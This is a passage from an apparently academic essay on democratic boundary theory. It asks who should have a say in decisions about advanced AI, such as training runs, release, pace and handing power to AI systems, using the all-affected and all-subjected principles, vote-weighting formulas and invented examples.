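If probable effects count, and "likely" means more likely than not, 6.89 billion people have no vote because there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing will happen to them. The other 1.11 billion could then risk everyone's lives, which is a strange result for a principle about control over one's own life. A lower threshold would fix this, but somebody has to choose it, and the whole world votes at a threshold of 1 in 100 while most of it does not at 1 in 20. Counting exposure to a risk as an effect would make everyone certain to be affected,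 but this version also needs a cut-off, because most decisions expose somebody to some tiny risk.

If everyone who might be affected by a decision should have a say in it, then everyone should have a vote on whether a company develops transformative AI. But they would have a vote even if the AI posed no danger, because the company could have spent the money on malaria vaccines instead, which could have affected other people. The same reasoning would give everyone a vote on minor decisions, such as the menu in the company's canteen.

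Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, seeks a middle position by including everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. If a state could lawfully stop the training run, and people could foresee the catastrophe, everyone in the world would belong to that state's demos. The canteen menu would no longer give anyone a claim to be included. But his rule sets the membership of a state's demos as a whole rather than decision by decision, so foreigners affected by AI policy might also get a say over schools and pensions. AI experts also disagree about which dangers are foreseeable.

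### Objections and replies

People hoped the principle would show where to draw the boundaries between electorates, but Lagerspetz objects that Goodin's version cannot do this. According to Goodin, there should ideally be no boundaries, yet any workable system needs them.

Arrhenius, as Lagerspetz reports him, compares the all-affected principle to utilitarianism. Nobody can calculate how much happiness every possible action would produce, but utilitarianism can still justify practical rules that do fairly well. Lagerspetz replies that utilitarians can judge which of two rules comes closer to their ideal because they measure both on a single scale. The all-affected principle has no such scale, since it is one requirement among many. If a worldwide vote is impossible, a vote of the largest available group, such as one country, is not necessarily the next best thing. The reasons against a worldwide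 vote may also count against a national one.

The invented example supports him. The 1.01 billion people who would gain money from the training run are a far larger share of the affected people than a panel of 500 chosen by lot from the whole world. But the panel would probably include hundreds of people who face the danger without sharing the profits, while the 1.01 billion would include none. So the larger group is not closer to the ideal in the way that matters here.

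Dahl's objection is weaker for the most dangerous AI decisions. Fung and Gray suggest that some results he found absurd may be advantages when a problem crosses borders. If a training run really could kill everyone, a worldwide electorate is a natural answer, because there is no one to exclude. For less dangerous decisions, such as the release of an ordinary chatbot, the principle still needs a way to exclude people.

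Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, counts only essential interests, by which he means interests in self-determination and in developing one's own life. This restriction answers a well-known example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The marriage affects the disappointed suitors, perhaps badly, but the principle gives them no vote on it, because a vote would override an essential interest of the person they want to marry. Warren thinks the restriction also removes the absurdity of everybody voting on everything.

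A critic can object that people disagree about which interests are essential, so somebody has to make a political choice before applying the principle. Deciding who counts as affected also affects people, which brings back the regress from the Stockholm example. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) responds by using the principle to design the procedure that draws the boundaries. Fung responds that the principle should adjust existing boundaries and does not have to create them from nothing.

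Fung's reply stops the regress, but it relies on people who already have votes to include others, and they have a reason to refuse. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a later chapter, Goodin recalls that campaigners for the British Reform Act of 1832 expected newly enfranchised middle-class voters to help poorer people win the vote too. Instead, many of those voters wanted to preserve the institutions they had once attacked. Sharing the vote would have made their own votes count for less. American voters would have the same reason to oppose giving foreigners a say over American laboratories.

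Lagerspetz also argues that including too many people can be as bad as including too few. If a million outsiders can vote on a decision that affects only a thousand people, the thousand lose control of their own affairs. Goodin thinks this is harmless, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would roughly cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters would instead vote on prejudice, or on preferences about how other people should live. Such votes could easily decide a worldwide ballot on how an AI assistant should discuss religion with users in one small country.

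### Votes in proportion to stakes

One solution is to let unaffected people vote but give their votes no weight. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that power over any decision should be proportional to what each person has at stake. Equal votes are then a special case, suitable for national elections because citizens have roughly similar stakes in them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election already uses unequal weights, since outsiders get a weight of zero.

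They measure a stake by comparing two options at a time. Let Iᵢ(x) stand for how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. The weight of person i's vote between x and y is

wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, so a person who would lose ten units has as much weight as one who would gain ten.

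Suppose f is the natural logarithm. An investor whose lifetime income would rise from 3 million to 3.3 million dollars gets a weight of about 0.10. A clerk whose lifetime income would fall from 100,000 to 70,000 dollars gets about 0.36, almost four times as much, although she would lose only a tenth of what the investor would gain.

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger sum of f(Iᵢ) always wins. The weights of those who vote for x add up to the total gains from x, and the weights of those who vote against it add up to the total losses, so a weighted majority for x means that its gains are larger than its losses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not think this makes voting pointless, because officials may know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which option they prefer.

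Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a simpler rule. If aᵢ is the degree to which a decision affects person i, her share of the vote is

vᵢ = aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where n is the number of people affected. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to one of them and very little to the other two. With equal votes, each proposal fails by two to one. With proportional votes, each passes, so everyone gets the result that matters most to her. They think this gives people more control over their own lives, which is why they favour it.

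Angell and Huseby reject giving extra weight to the badly off, partly because they think people should settle disagreements about social justice by voting. They also claim that under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule, a barely affected person who is slightly worse off than justice requires could outweigh someone with far more at stake. This does not seem to follow, because the rule weights people by how much difference the decision makes to them. A barely affected person would get little weight unless the rule gave extreme priority to the badly off.

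Neither rule gives extra votes for expertise. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that knowledge does not entitle anyone to represent other people's interests. On their view, an AI researcher can persuade voters with good arguments, but she should have no more votes than someone else with the same stake.

### The weights in the invented example

The table applies Angell and Huseby's formula to the training run. The first share counts only money. The second also counts the 1 per cent chance of death, valuing every life at 10 million dollars, so each person faces an expected loss of 100,000 dollars. Using one value for everyone avoids treating a poor person's life as worth less because she could pay less to protect it.

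| Group | People | Money gained or lost, each | Share of votes, money only | Net stake each, with the danger | Share of votes, with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff | 10 million | +300,000 | 30% | +200,000 | 0.25% |
| People who lose work | 100 million | −30,000 | 30% | −130,000 | 1.6% |
| Customers | 1 billion | +4,000 | 40% | −96,000 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 6.89 billion | 0 | 0% | −100,000 | 86.1% |

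When only money counts, owners and staff make up one in 800 people but have 30 per cent of the votes. If everyone votes in their own interest, the proposal passes with 70 per cent of the votes.

Lagerspetz worries that the all-affected principle could support giving richer people more say. Nineteenth-century Prussia divided voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, which allowed the richest 13 to 20 per cent of men to dominate its politics. Defenders of such systems argued, among other things, that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property. Lagerspetz regards the systems as instruments of class rule, but he thinks this argument was consistent and that supporters of the all-affected principle have no obvious way to reject it.

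Angell and Huseby reply that poor people also have strong interests, such as housing and keeping their way of life, and that a little more control matters most to those who have least. They concede that some rich people would still end up with more influence.

Angell and Huseby also discuss an alternative from Goodin and the political theorist Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that matter to them. An AI investor who used votes on AI would then have fewer left for other decisions. Angell and Huseby object that this treats equal voting power as an end in itself. Someone whose life depends on many decisions would have to spread her votes thinly, and would have less control over her life than someone affected by only one.

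When the weights take the danger into account, they become nearly equal. Compared with someone who has only her life at stake, a person who loses work has 1.3 times the vote, a customer has 0.96 times, and owners and staff have twice the vote each. Owners and staff are too few to change the result, and the proposal loses by 99.75 per cent to 0.25. The weights are so close because death counts as the same loss for everybody on this measure, and even a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs most people's economic gains or losses. If voters were choosing between a safer and a riskier way to train the same system, with identical profits, their weights would be exactly equal.

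The near-equality depends on the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, each person's expected loss falls to 1,000 dollars. An owner's net stake is 299,000 dollars, so she has 299 votes for every one held by a person with only her life at stake. Owners and staff together have nearly 19 per cent of the votes. Customers would also gain on balance, by 3,000 dollars each. The company could therefore raise the share of votes in favour from a quarter of one per cent to about 37 per cent by persuading officials that the danger is a hundred times smaller.

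Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes is hard to do for AI. Lagerspetz argues that all such schemes assume people already agree about what is at stake, for whom, how much, and how to balance it fairly, although these are the things people mostly argue about in politics. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply, that officials often know the rough size of the stakes, works for a local road but works badly when the two sides mainly disagree about whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The best solution may be to treat everyone's stake as equal whenever there is a credible danger to everyone's life, without calculating any further.

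### Counting stakes in years of life

The calculation above treats death as equally bad for everyone. If stakes are measured in years of life instead, young people have more to lose. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 20-year-old who expects 60 more years loses 0.6 of a year on average, and an 80-year-old who expects 10 more years loses 0.1, so the younger person's vote would count six times as much.

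Under the same measure, a 20-year-old in a poor country who will probably live only 40 more years would get two-thirds of that vote. Poor countries might still do well overall because their populations are younger, but few people would accept this as a reason to give her a smaller vote.

Young children would have the most years at stake but be unable to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that trustees should hold the votes of people who cannot represent themselves. On major political questions, they suggest spreading children's share over the whole electorate rather than giving it to parents. People not yet born raise harder questions, since nobody knows how many there will be.

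Counting years can also put the generations on opposite sides. Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, the same system would give everyone an extra six months of life through better medicine. Allowing for the chance of catastrophe, the average gain is still about 0.5 of a year. The 80-year-old gains 0.4 of a year overall, while the 20-year-old loses 0.1. The older person would support the training run, and their vote would have nearly four times the weight of the younger person's. So the choice between counting lives and counting years can change whose vote has more weight, and sometimes which side wins.

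### The five decisions

When training a possibly critical system poses a credible danger, the principle clearly implies that everyone alive should have a say, with roughly equal weight. It gives no clear answer when the danger is remote or experts disagree about whether it exists, because how many people get a say then depends on how large a risk must be to count.

By the time someone wants to use or release a system, people know more about it and can better guess whom it will affect. If a company publishes the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, anyone in the world could be a victim. Refusing to publish also affects people, such as patients whose doctors might have used the model to find a treatment, and by the argument about the two towns, those patients should have a say too. It is unclear who should have a say over an ordinary chatbot, which affects millions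 of people slightly, because the principle has no rule for when slight effects are enough to give someone a say.

The pace of AI development affects everyone, though nobody in particular sets it. Warren thinks the principle is especially useful in such cases because it can identify affected people who have nobody to hold responsible, and so give a reason to create an institution accountable to them. He mentions the Paris climate agreement as a step of this kind. The principle does not settle which of the many choices that determine the pace should go to a vote.

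Even a single vote on the pace of AI development could have no clear winner. Suppose a third of voters like full speed best, then a year's delay, then a ban. Another third prefer the delay, then the ban, then full speed. The rest want a ban, but would take full speed over a delay because they think a delay would only help a rival country catch up. Majorities then prefer full speed to the delay, the delay to the ban, and the ban to full speed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights prevent such a cycle, because each option gets a single total and the highest total wins. But this requires officials to measure each person's stake in every pair of options.

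The person using an AI assistant has a large stake in whether it follows her instructions, and so does a job applicant if an employer uses it to reject her. Someone on another continent who only dislikes the answers it gives to strangers should not count, but Lagerspetz warns that it is an old and difficult problem to define harm in a way that excludes such dislikes without deciding for people what is good for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey write that being able to leave can sometimes replace a vote. A user who can easily switch to another assistant already has some power over the company, but the job applicant does not. If one system became powerful enough to run much of the economy, everyone would have a large stake in whom it obeyed, but it is unclear when a product becomes such a system.

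If a state plans to impose its terms on the rest of the world, everyone else has an enormous stake and should take part in the decision. The principle is much harder to apply when people hand power to AI gradually. When a tax office lets software make one more kind of decision, it affects a few thousand people a little, and perhaps nobody outside the country. Together, such steps could affect everyone, although no single step would have justified a worldwide vote. Fung and Gray report that some contributors to their book would apply the principle to power as well as to individual decisions, so that people could challenge the way an institution had come to control their lives. Even then, somebody would have to notice the change while people could still reverse it.

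## The view that everyone subjected should have a say

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces, but not to people whose lives it merely changes. It rests on the difference between harming people and having power over them. For example, a new bakery can ruin an old one by selling better bread, and a city inspector can ruin it by ordering the owner to close. Both harm the owner, but only the inspector has power over her, and she can demand to know what entitles him to give the order.

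For decisions about AI, the all-subjected principle seems at first to call for a much smaller electorate than the all-affected principle. The size of the difference depends on what counts as power over someone, and supporters of the all-subjected principle disagree about that.

### Why people can demand a say over power

*Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) starts from autonomy, the idea that people should to some degree control their own lives. It uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, in which an autonomous person has the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion may leave her mental capacity and most of her options untouched, but it always reduces her independence. A traveller loses an option when a landslide blocks her road, but if a soldier blocks it, she also has to submit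 to his will. A slave whose master allows him many pleasant choices still lacks autonomy because he is subject to his master's will.

Abizadeh argues that anyone who coerces people must either stop or justify the coercion to them as free and equal persons. He thinks liberals and democrats disagree about what this justification requires. For a liberal, it is enough that everyone could in principle accept the reasons, so an enlightened autocrat could pass the test by issuing fair laws. For a democrat, the justification requires that the people under the laws actually take part in making them, by voting or in some other way. Abizadeh leaves open whether people take part directly or through representatives, but he rules out a system in which a permanent majority imposes its wishes on a permanent minority without giving reasons.

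A baker who opens a new shop doesn't owe a rival baker a say in that decision, because the rival still decides for herself what to do next. If being affected were enough for a say, anyone opening a shop would have to consult their competitors first.

Andrić (2020) criticized the all-subjected principle in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* In a later paper, which Bowman (2022) included in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Andrić defended the principle by arguing from the meaning of "democracy" as government of the people by the same people.

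1. A group should be entitled to govern another group only if both have exactly the same members.
2. In a democracy, a group governs by making democratic decisions, so it should make such decisions only over its own members.
3. Democratic decisions give each member of the deciding group equal rights to take part.
4. So a person should be entitled to take part in a decision if, and only if, the decision governs her.

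The same steps can also lead to the all-affected principle, if one starts from the idea that a group should determine its own affairs and counts anything that affects its interests as its affairs. Andrić therefore has to show that his starting point is better, which he does with examples. If a state must choose whether to subsidize its metal industry or its timber industry, and a neighbouring country's economy depends on the choice, few people think the neighbours should have a vote. The all-affected principle looks stronger if the state decides to invade the neighbours, because it seems to explain why the state may not decide alone.

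Andrić replies that the neighbours' lack of a vote does not explain why the invasion is wrong. If they had votes but were too few to win, the invasion would still be wrong, so it must be wrong for some other reason, such as the harm it does. This is a good reply, but it proves less than he claims. It shows that a vote would not make the invasion right, but excluding the neighbours could still be a separate wrong. Similarly, a surgeon who botches an operation that the patient never agreed to wrongs her twice, and operating more skilfully would remove only one of the wrongs.

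Another objection is that one vote among millions, let alone billions, gives a voter no control over anything and so cannot make that person self-governing. Andrić accepts this but replies that self-government belongs to the group, not to each voter. If the group excludes one person who has to obey its decisions, it governs itself a little less fully.

### Coercion at the border

On Abizadeh's version of the principle, a person is subject to a decision if it coerces her. The state coerces people by acting on them directly, as when a guard holds someone back, and by threatening them with penalties. Border controls do both, to foreigners as well as citizens. So if coercion needs democratic justification, foreigners should have a say in how a country controls its borders.

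The usual reply is that democracy requires a limited people, which governs itself partly by controlling its own membership. Abizadeh answers that, because of the regress behind the boundary problem, a democrat cannot treat the existing limits as given, and he concludes that the demos is in principle unbounded. This does not commit him to opening or abolishing borders. Ontario and Manitoba have a border that people cross freely, and both provinces share control over it through Canada's federal institutions.

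Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls prevent people from doing something without coercing them. In his view, prevention can limit someone's freedom without undermining her autonomy, so it does not entitle her to a vote. A prisoner forced to break stones has to do what the guards want, whereas a traveller turned back at a border can still choose among many other things. The difference is real, but it depends on the traveller's remaining options, which are far worse for someone turned away by every safe country than for someone turned away from a holiday destination.

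*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes a narrower limit, under which coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist who has to obey French traffic laws for a week would have no claim to a vote in France, but someone who lived permanently under rules she could not escape would have a claim to a vote where she lived.

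### Being addressed by law

The political scientist Ludvig Beckman argues, in his paper in Bowman's collection, that the principle should be about law instead of coercion, because a robber coerces his victim without making her subject to any rule. He considers three conceptions of law. One, from the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, is that laws are commands backed by threats, which most people habitually obey. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this would make the state just a very successful robber. Law can also exist without threats. Members of parliament have a legal duty to follow the procedures for making laws, but they usually face no punishment if they fail to.

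Beckman prefers the view that law is a system with rules of conduct, rules for making and changing them, and someone with the authority to settle what the rules require. States have such systems, but so do housing associations, sports clubs, companies and some pirate crews. On this view, everyone subject to a company's rules has a presumptive claim to a say in making them, although other reasons may outweigh that claim.

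Beckman does not extend the claim to social norms, such as table manners. People may follow them strictly and punish each other for breaking them, but nobody decides what they are, so there is no decision to take part in. He imagines dinner guests who discover that they follow conflicting rules of etiquette and agree on a procedure for choosing between them. The rules then become law in his sense, and everyone who has to follow them can ask to be included.

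### Laws that reach abroad

Many people like the all-subjected principle because it seems to justify roughly the electorates that already exist. Goodin and Arrhenius, also in Bowman's collection, argue that it doesn't justify them. States often apply their laws to people abroad. A Swedish law could forbid anyone in the world to run an online betting site. An Australian who ran one would be breaking Swedish law, even if Sweden never prosecuted him, so by this principle he should have had a vote on it.

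Some laws bind people outside the country that makes them. The USA PATRIOT Act forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. Goodin's chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, adds that states have long claimed the right to prosecute pirates of any nationality and people who counterfeit their currency abroad. If everyone subjected to a law should have a say in it, the people who run an American AI company could claim a vote on the EU's AI Act, which binds them too.

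The principle can also include too few people. Imagine a Californian law under which anyone who trains an AI model above a certain size must have a licence, and suppose that only five companies train models that large. The law can be read in two ways:

- If you train such a model, you must have a licence.
- Everyone must make sure that, if they train such a model, they have a licence.

On the narrow reading, the law binds only the five companies, so only the people who run them get a vote, even though the law is meant to protect residents. Goodin and Arrhenius give the example of pollution rules, which the polluters would vote on but the people who drink the water would not. On the wide reading, the law binds everyone in California, including people who will never train a model. If the condition of being in California is also read widely, the law binds everyone in the world.

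Reading the territorial condition narrowly and the others widely comes closest to matching existing electorates, because everyone in California then has a duty and nobody elsewhere does. Goodin and Arrhenius object that supporters would be choosing this reading because it gives the result they want. Residents would also get a vote for an odd reason, the remote possibility that they will train a large model themselves, while their need for protection would not count.

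This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the principle as a description of current practice, but less so for Abizadeh, who already thinks that democracies wrongly exclude foreigners. Goodin and Arrhenius also object that a government can go to war, leave a treaty or declare a state of emergency without passing any law, and people would still expect some democratic control over such decisions. This objection applies less clearly to Abizadeh than to Beckman, because Abizadeh can count an invasion, which coerces people, though leaving a treaty may coerce nobody. Goodin and Arrhenius suspect that being subject to a law is best understood as one particularly important way of being affected.

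### Lasting power

Someone can have power over a person without threatening them or making laws for them. According to *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, democracy should regulate social power, the ability, based on shared beliefs, to make others do what they otherwise would not. Such power exists in stable relationships, inside and outside the state. It can also shape what people want, so that they no longer notice a conflict with their own interests. The sociologist Steven Lukes called this the third dimension of power.

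This version of the principle differs from Beckman's view of social norms by treating them as "decisions by accretion", which many people make together without a vote. This allows it to include power that grows gradually, but makes it hard to say when the power begins or what exactly people should have a say in. Nobody is in charge of a norm, so a person under its power has no one to demand a ballot from.

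The chapter offers this idea as a better form of the all-affected principle, but it also suits supporters of the all-subjected principle. The slave with the generous master, for example, lives under the master's power even if the master never gives an order or makes a threat, because he can do so whenever he likes.

### The five decisions

The table shows what each decision does to people outside the organization that makes it.

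| Decision | Does it coerce them? | Does it place them under law? | Does it put them under lasting power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a possibly critical system | No | No | Not yet |
| Use or release it | Only if somebody uses it to force them | Users may have to follow the provider's rules, but publishing weights binds nobody | Only if they come to depend on it |
| Set the pace | Only if a government enforces a limit | Only if the limit is a law, which would mainly bind laboratories | Unclear, since nobody in particular sets the pace |
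| Choose its aims and whom it obeys | Only where officials enforce its decisions | Yes, where an institution adopts its rules | Yes, if they cannot avoid it |
| Impose the result or hand power to it | Yes, if a state imposes it, but a gradual handover may involve no threats | Yes, if there are standing rules, but a single threat is not law | Yes |

When directors in California approve a training run, they give no orders to anyone outside the company. They do not threaten people in Kenya or issue rules that Kenyans must follow. The all-subjected principle would therefore give Kenyans no say over the run itself, even if the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent, whereas the all-affected principle would count the danger to them.

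Americans would have a stronger claim to a say than Kenyans. They live under the laws that allow the training run and the trespass laws that keep protesters out of the data centre, so they are entitled to a say in whether to change those laws. The principle therefore leads back to a national electorate for this decision, even though the danger extends beyond the United States.

The result is different if a country builds such a system and then forbids everyone else to build one. If it publishes the rules, sends inspectors, and threatens to destroy any data centre that breaks them, it is coercing people abroad and has lasting power over them. If it also sets up a body to interpret the rules, Beckman's conception of law may apply as well. A single ultimatum would be more like the robber's threat, so Beckman's version might give its victims no claim to a say. That is a reason not to rely on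 that version alone.

Because the ban only prevents people in other countries from doing one thing, Miller's distinction could plausibly justify denying them a say if the ban covers a few dangerous experiments. This is much less plausible if advanced AI has become the basis of medicine, industry and defence, since they would then lose much of their ability to shape their own future. They would also be subject to the ban involuntarily and indefinitely, so even the narrower rule about coercion would give them a claim to a say.

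The principle thus has the awkward implication that a government owes foreigners a vote if it forbids them to carry out a reckless training run, but not if it permits one at home. Supporters can appeal to the exception for self-defence, which would cover a ban on dangerous systems. It would not cover a ban meant to preserve one country's lead, and people in the excluded countries could reasonably suspect that any particular ban had that purpose.

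Export controls are a milder case. If a government only stops its own companies from selling chips abroad, foreign buyers lose something they wanted but receive no orders, so they have no claim to a say on this view. But if it tells the owner of a foreign data centre which customers he may serve, he becomes subject to its law and does have a claim.

### Companies, agencies and the people under their systems

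Suppose a foreign company's AI system comes to run a small country's hospitals, payments and electricity grid. The company makes no threats, and the government signed the contract voluntarily. But after ten years, no other supplier could take over without months of chaos, and the company can change its terms whenever it likes. Lasting power describes this situation best, although the definition would need to include power that comes from dependence as well as from shared beliefs. Coercion describes it poorly, and law only partly, because the contract binds the ministry and not the patients. Under the broader definition of lasting power, the country's people should have a say in how the company uses its position, but not in what it pays its staff or which products it sells elsewhere.

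People could have a say here without a seat on the company's board. If the government could realistically cancel the contract, its voters would already have some control through national elections. Otherwise, their votes would count for little, because the person they elected would not be in charge.

Ordinary people can also live under AI systems that they did not choose. A woman who applies for housing benefit may be refused because a model has rated her claim as suspicious. She is subject to the benefit law and, if she is a citizen, has a vote on it. But no legislature adopted the pattern in the training data that led to her refusal, and perhaps no official knows what it is. In Beckman's terms, the pattern is less like a law than like a rule of etiquette, which governs people although nobody decided on it. His example of the dinner guests suggests a remedy. An agency could be required to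 write down its criteria and adopt them by a procedure, and the people who must live with those criteria could then claim a part in that procedure.

Many workers face a similar problem. A delivery driver whose app sets how much work he gets each morning may never be told what to do, but he arranges his life around what the app seems to reward. Beckman's version counts him as subjected if the company has written rules for drivers and someone to interpret them. The version based on lasting power counts him with or without such rules, unless he can easily find other work.

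In all these cases, the people and organizations that use the system hold the power. It is a separate question whether the AI system itself could be subject to law and so have its own claim to a say.

### Whether the claim comes too late

The principle gives outsiders a claim to a say only once somebody has power over them. This is early enough for tax law, because voters can repeal a bad tax. But if a state or company used AI to gain power that nobody could challenge, the people under it would gain a claim only when they could no longer enforce it. A principle meant to protect people from unaccountable power should help them while they can still prevent it.

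Supporters can answer that the principle already covers people who are not yet subject to a law. Goodin and Arrhenius define it as covering everyone who would be subject to a law if it passed, since no one is subject to a law before then. They also discuss Americans aged 17, whom the law on military registration will bind when they turn 18. It seems reasonable to count them already, because they will come under the law without doing anything, whereas an Australian would come under a law for Swedish residents only if he chose to move to Sweden.

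People who might one day live under an AI-backed power are more like the 17-year-olds, since they would not have to do anything to come under it. But the 17-year-olds are almost certain to reach their next birthday. For a training run to lead to worldwide domination, the system would have to turn out as powerful as feared, and its owners would have to keep control of it, decide to dominate others, and succeed. If each of these four steps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If that is enough for a say, the principle needs a threshold for how likely subjection must be, which is the same difficulty the all-affected principle has with risk. If it is not enough, people have to wait before they get a say.

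The better reply is that the all-subjected principle was never meant to be outsiders' only protection. Andrić's argument about the invasion applies here. Directors who approve a training run with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone may be doing something terrible, but it is terrible because of the danger, which people who voted against the run would still face even if the directors won a worldwide vote. On this view, the duty not to harm others protects outsiders at the training stage, and the right to a say protects them once somebody starts giving orders. The question of whether some things may never be done to others, whatever the vote, belongs more to moral theory than to a theory of the demos.

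Relying on a duty not to expose others to serious danger works well when the danger is large and plain, but less well when experts disagree about its size. Everyone can accept the duty and still disagree about whether a particular training run breaks it. Someone has to decide, and if outsiders have no say, the decision falls to the company or its own government, both of which may gain from the run and so may have reason not to enforce the duty.

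The duty not to harm also leaves out some of the principle's main concerns. Suppose a company builds a safe system, shares the profits generously, and gradually takes over most of the decisions that governments used to make. People live longer and have more money. Nobody has been harmed in the ordinary sense, but everyone is now in the position of the slave with the generous master. A defender of the duty could reply that putting people under unaccountable power is itself a harm. That is reasonable, but it implies that the company needed people's agreement before taking over, so they had a claim to a say before the power existed.

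The most defensible version of the principle would therefore entitle people to a say in any decision that would foreseeably put them under lasting power, at the time it is made. Outsiders could demand a say in a project meant to dominate them, in the terms of a contract their country could not later leave, and in the early steps of a handover. They would still have no claim to a say in a training run that was dangerous but would not foreseeably put them under such power.

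## People not yet born, and AI systems, as members

Many of the people who would live under lasting power of this kind do not exist yet. If a government gives its courts to an AI system that nobody can later remove, people born in 2090 will live under it all their lives, and they cannot object now. Anyone who wants affected or subjected people to have a say has to decide whether these people count and, if they do, who should speak for them. The usual proposal is to appoint proxies.

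Democracies have a mixed record of serving future generations. According to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), they do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and providing early education. But they still tend to prefer policies with quick benefits, because the people who would gain from slower ones cannot vote today.

### Whether today's decisions affect future people

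The all-affected principle seems to cover future people easily, which is a problem for it because people who do not exist yet cannot take part in decisions.

Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007) defends the principle by denying that political decisions affect people who live several generations later. Tännsjö relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that a major policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and that a child conceived a month later would be a different child. Parfit thought that after three centuries, none of the people living in a community would have existed if it had chosen a different policy.

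Suppose a parliament votes to pause large AI training runs for ten years. A woman alive in 2400 may dislike the world that resulted, but without the pause she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, the pause has not made her worse off. The people who would have lived without the pause never exist, and Tännsjö finds it hard to believe that failing to create someone affects them.

Critics told him that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will all want to avoid radioactive waste. He answered that each of them will owe her existence to the way we disposed of it, so none has an interest in our having disposed of it differently. He still thinks careless disposal is wrong, but that it can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

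Tännsjö admits an exception for harm that lies dormant. Someone could hide a can of poisoned food that kills a stranger many generations later, and the stranger would have existed anyway. He thinks such cases have little relevance to politics, but they could have more with AI. An engineer might hide an instruction in the software that runs a city's water supply and set it to act in eighty years. Until then it would change nobody's life, so its victims would have existed without it.

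For decisions about the distant future, Tännsjö would treat democracy as a way of finding the right answer rather than a way of adding up interests. This idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If three voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the figure rises as more voters join. The theorem assumes that a right answer exists, that people look for it, and that they do better than chance. The last two assumptions are doubtful when everyone voting would enjoy the early benefits of a technology and people not yet alive would bear much of the risk. Adding voters with the same bias would not correct it.

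### Being bound by earlier generations

The all-subjected principle avoids some of this difficulty, because a rule can bind a person without making her worse off. Bengtson's dissertation *Who Should Decide?* (2020) gives the example of Lola, a pregnant patriot who signs her future child up for twelve months of military service at age 19, with no way to opt out. She does this for the child's own good, because she fears the child would choose to travel instead. Bengtson then imagines a country that does the same to everyone born after a certain date. The country does not need the soldiers, but it believes discipline will improve their characters and does not trust them to choose it.

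Nobody knows who these future conscripts will be, and some may exist only because of the policy, but they will still have to report for duty. Bengtson concludes that under the all-subjected principle they have a claim to be included in the decision. He makes the same argument about a constitution that denies later generations certain choices because the present generation does not trust them to choose well.

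Later generations can repeal most laws, which weakens their complaint that they had no say in making them. If people in 2100 still live under a law from 2026, they do so partly because they have kept it. The complaint is much stronger when they cannot change the rule, or can do so only with enormous difficulty.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, a reply to the philosopher Axel Gosseries, Beckman (2025) has doubts about extending democratic legitimacy across generations. He rejects the argument that legitimacy applies between present and future people because today's decisions govern those who come later. But he also rejects the argument that such relations can never be legitimate because future people cannot authorize anything, since he thinks representation can sometimes be legitimate without authorization. A proxy for future people might therefore be a legitimate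 representative even though nobody appointed her on their behalf, but democracy might not require such a proxy.

Bengtson thinks that neither inclusion principle works. He is more sympathetic to the view that democracy is valuable because it lets people relate to one another as equals. On his reading, relating this way requires being able to adjust to one another's conduct and talk to one another. People alive today can do neither with people in the distant future, so this view gives future people no place in today's electorate, even on climate policy.

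This seems wrong for the most extreme cases. A generation that fixed the rules for all its successors would hold power over them that they could not respond to or escape. Anyone who values equal relations should find that troubling, and the lack of any conversation between the generations makes it worse.

### Different options, different people

Even if future people should have proxies, which Tännsjö doubts, it is unclear whom the proxies would represent, because different decisions bring different people into existence. Tännsjö illustrates this with one policy that leads to ten billion very happy people and another that leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. The table adapts his example to a choice between careful and fast development of AI. The well-being numbers are invented, and zero marks a life only just worth living.

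| Group | Well-being of each person if development is careful | Well-being of each person if development is fast |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 60 | 70 |
| 10 billion future people | 80 | They never exist |
| 11 billion other future people | They never exist | 5 |

People alive now gain a little from fast development, while people born later do far better if development is careful. If people vote for the option that is better for them, and proxies vote for the option that is better for those they represent, the result depends on who counts as a member.

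| Who has a vote | Votes for careful | Votes for fast |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who will exist either way | 0 | 8 billion |
| People who will exist under the option chosen, if that is careful | 10 billion | 8 billion |
| People who will exist under the option chosen, if that is fast | 0 | 19 billion |
| All possible people | 10 billion | 19 billion |

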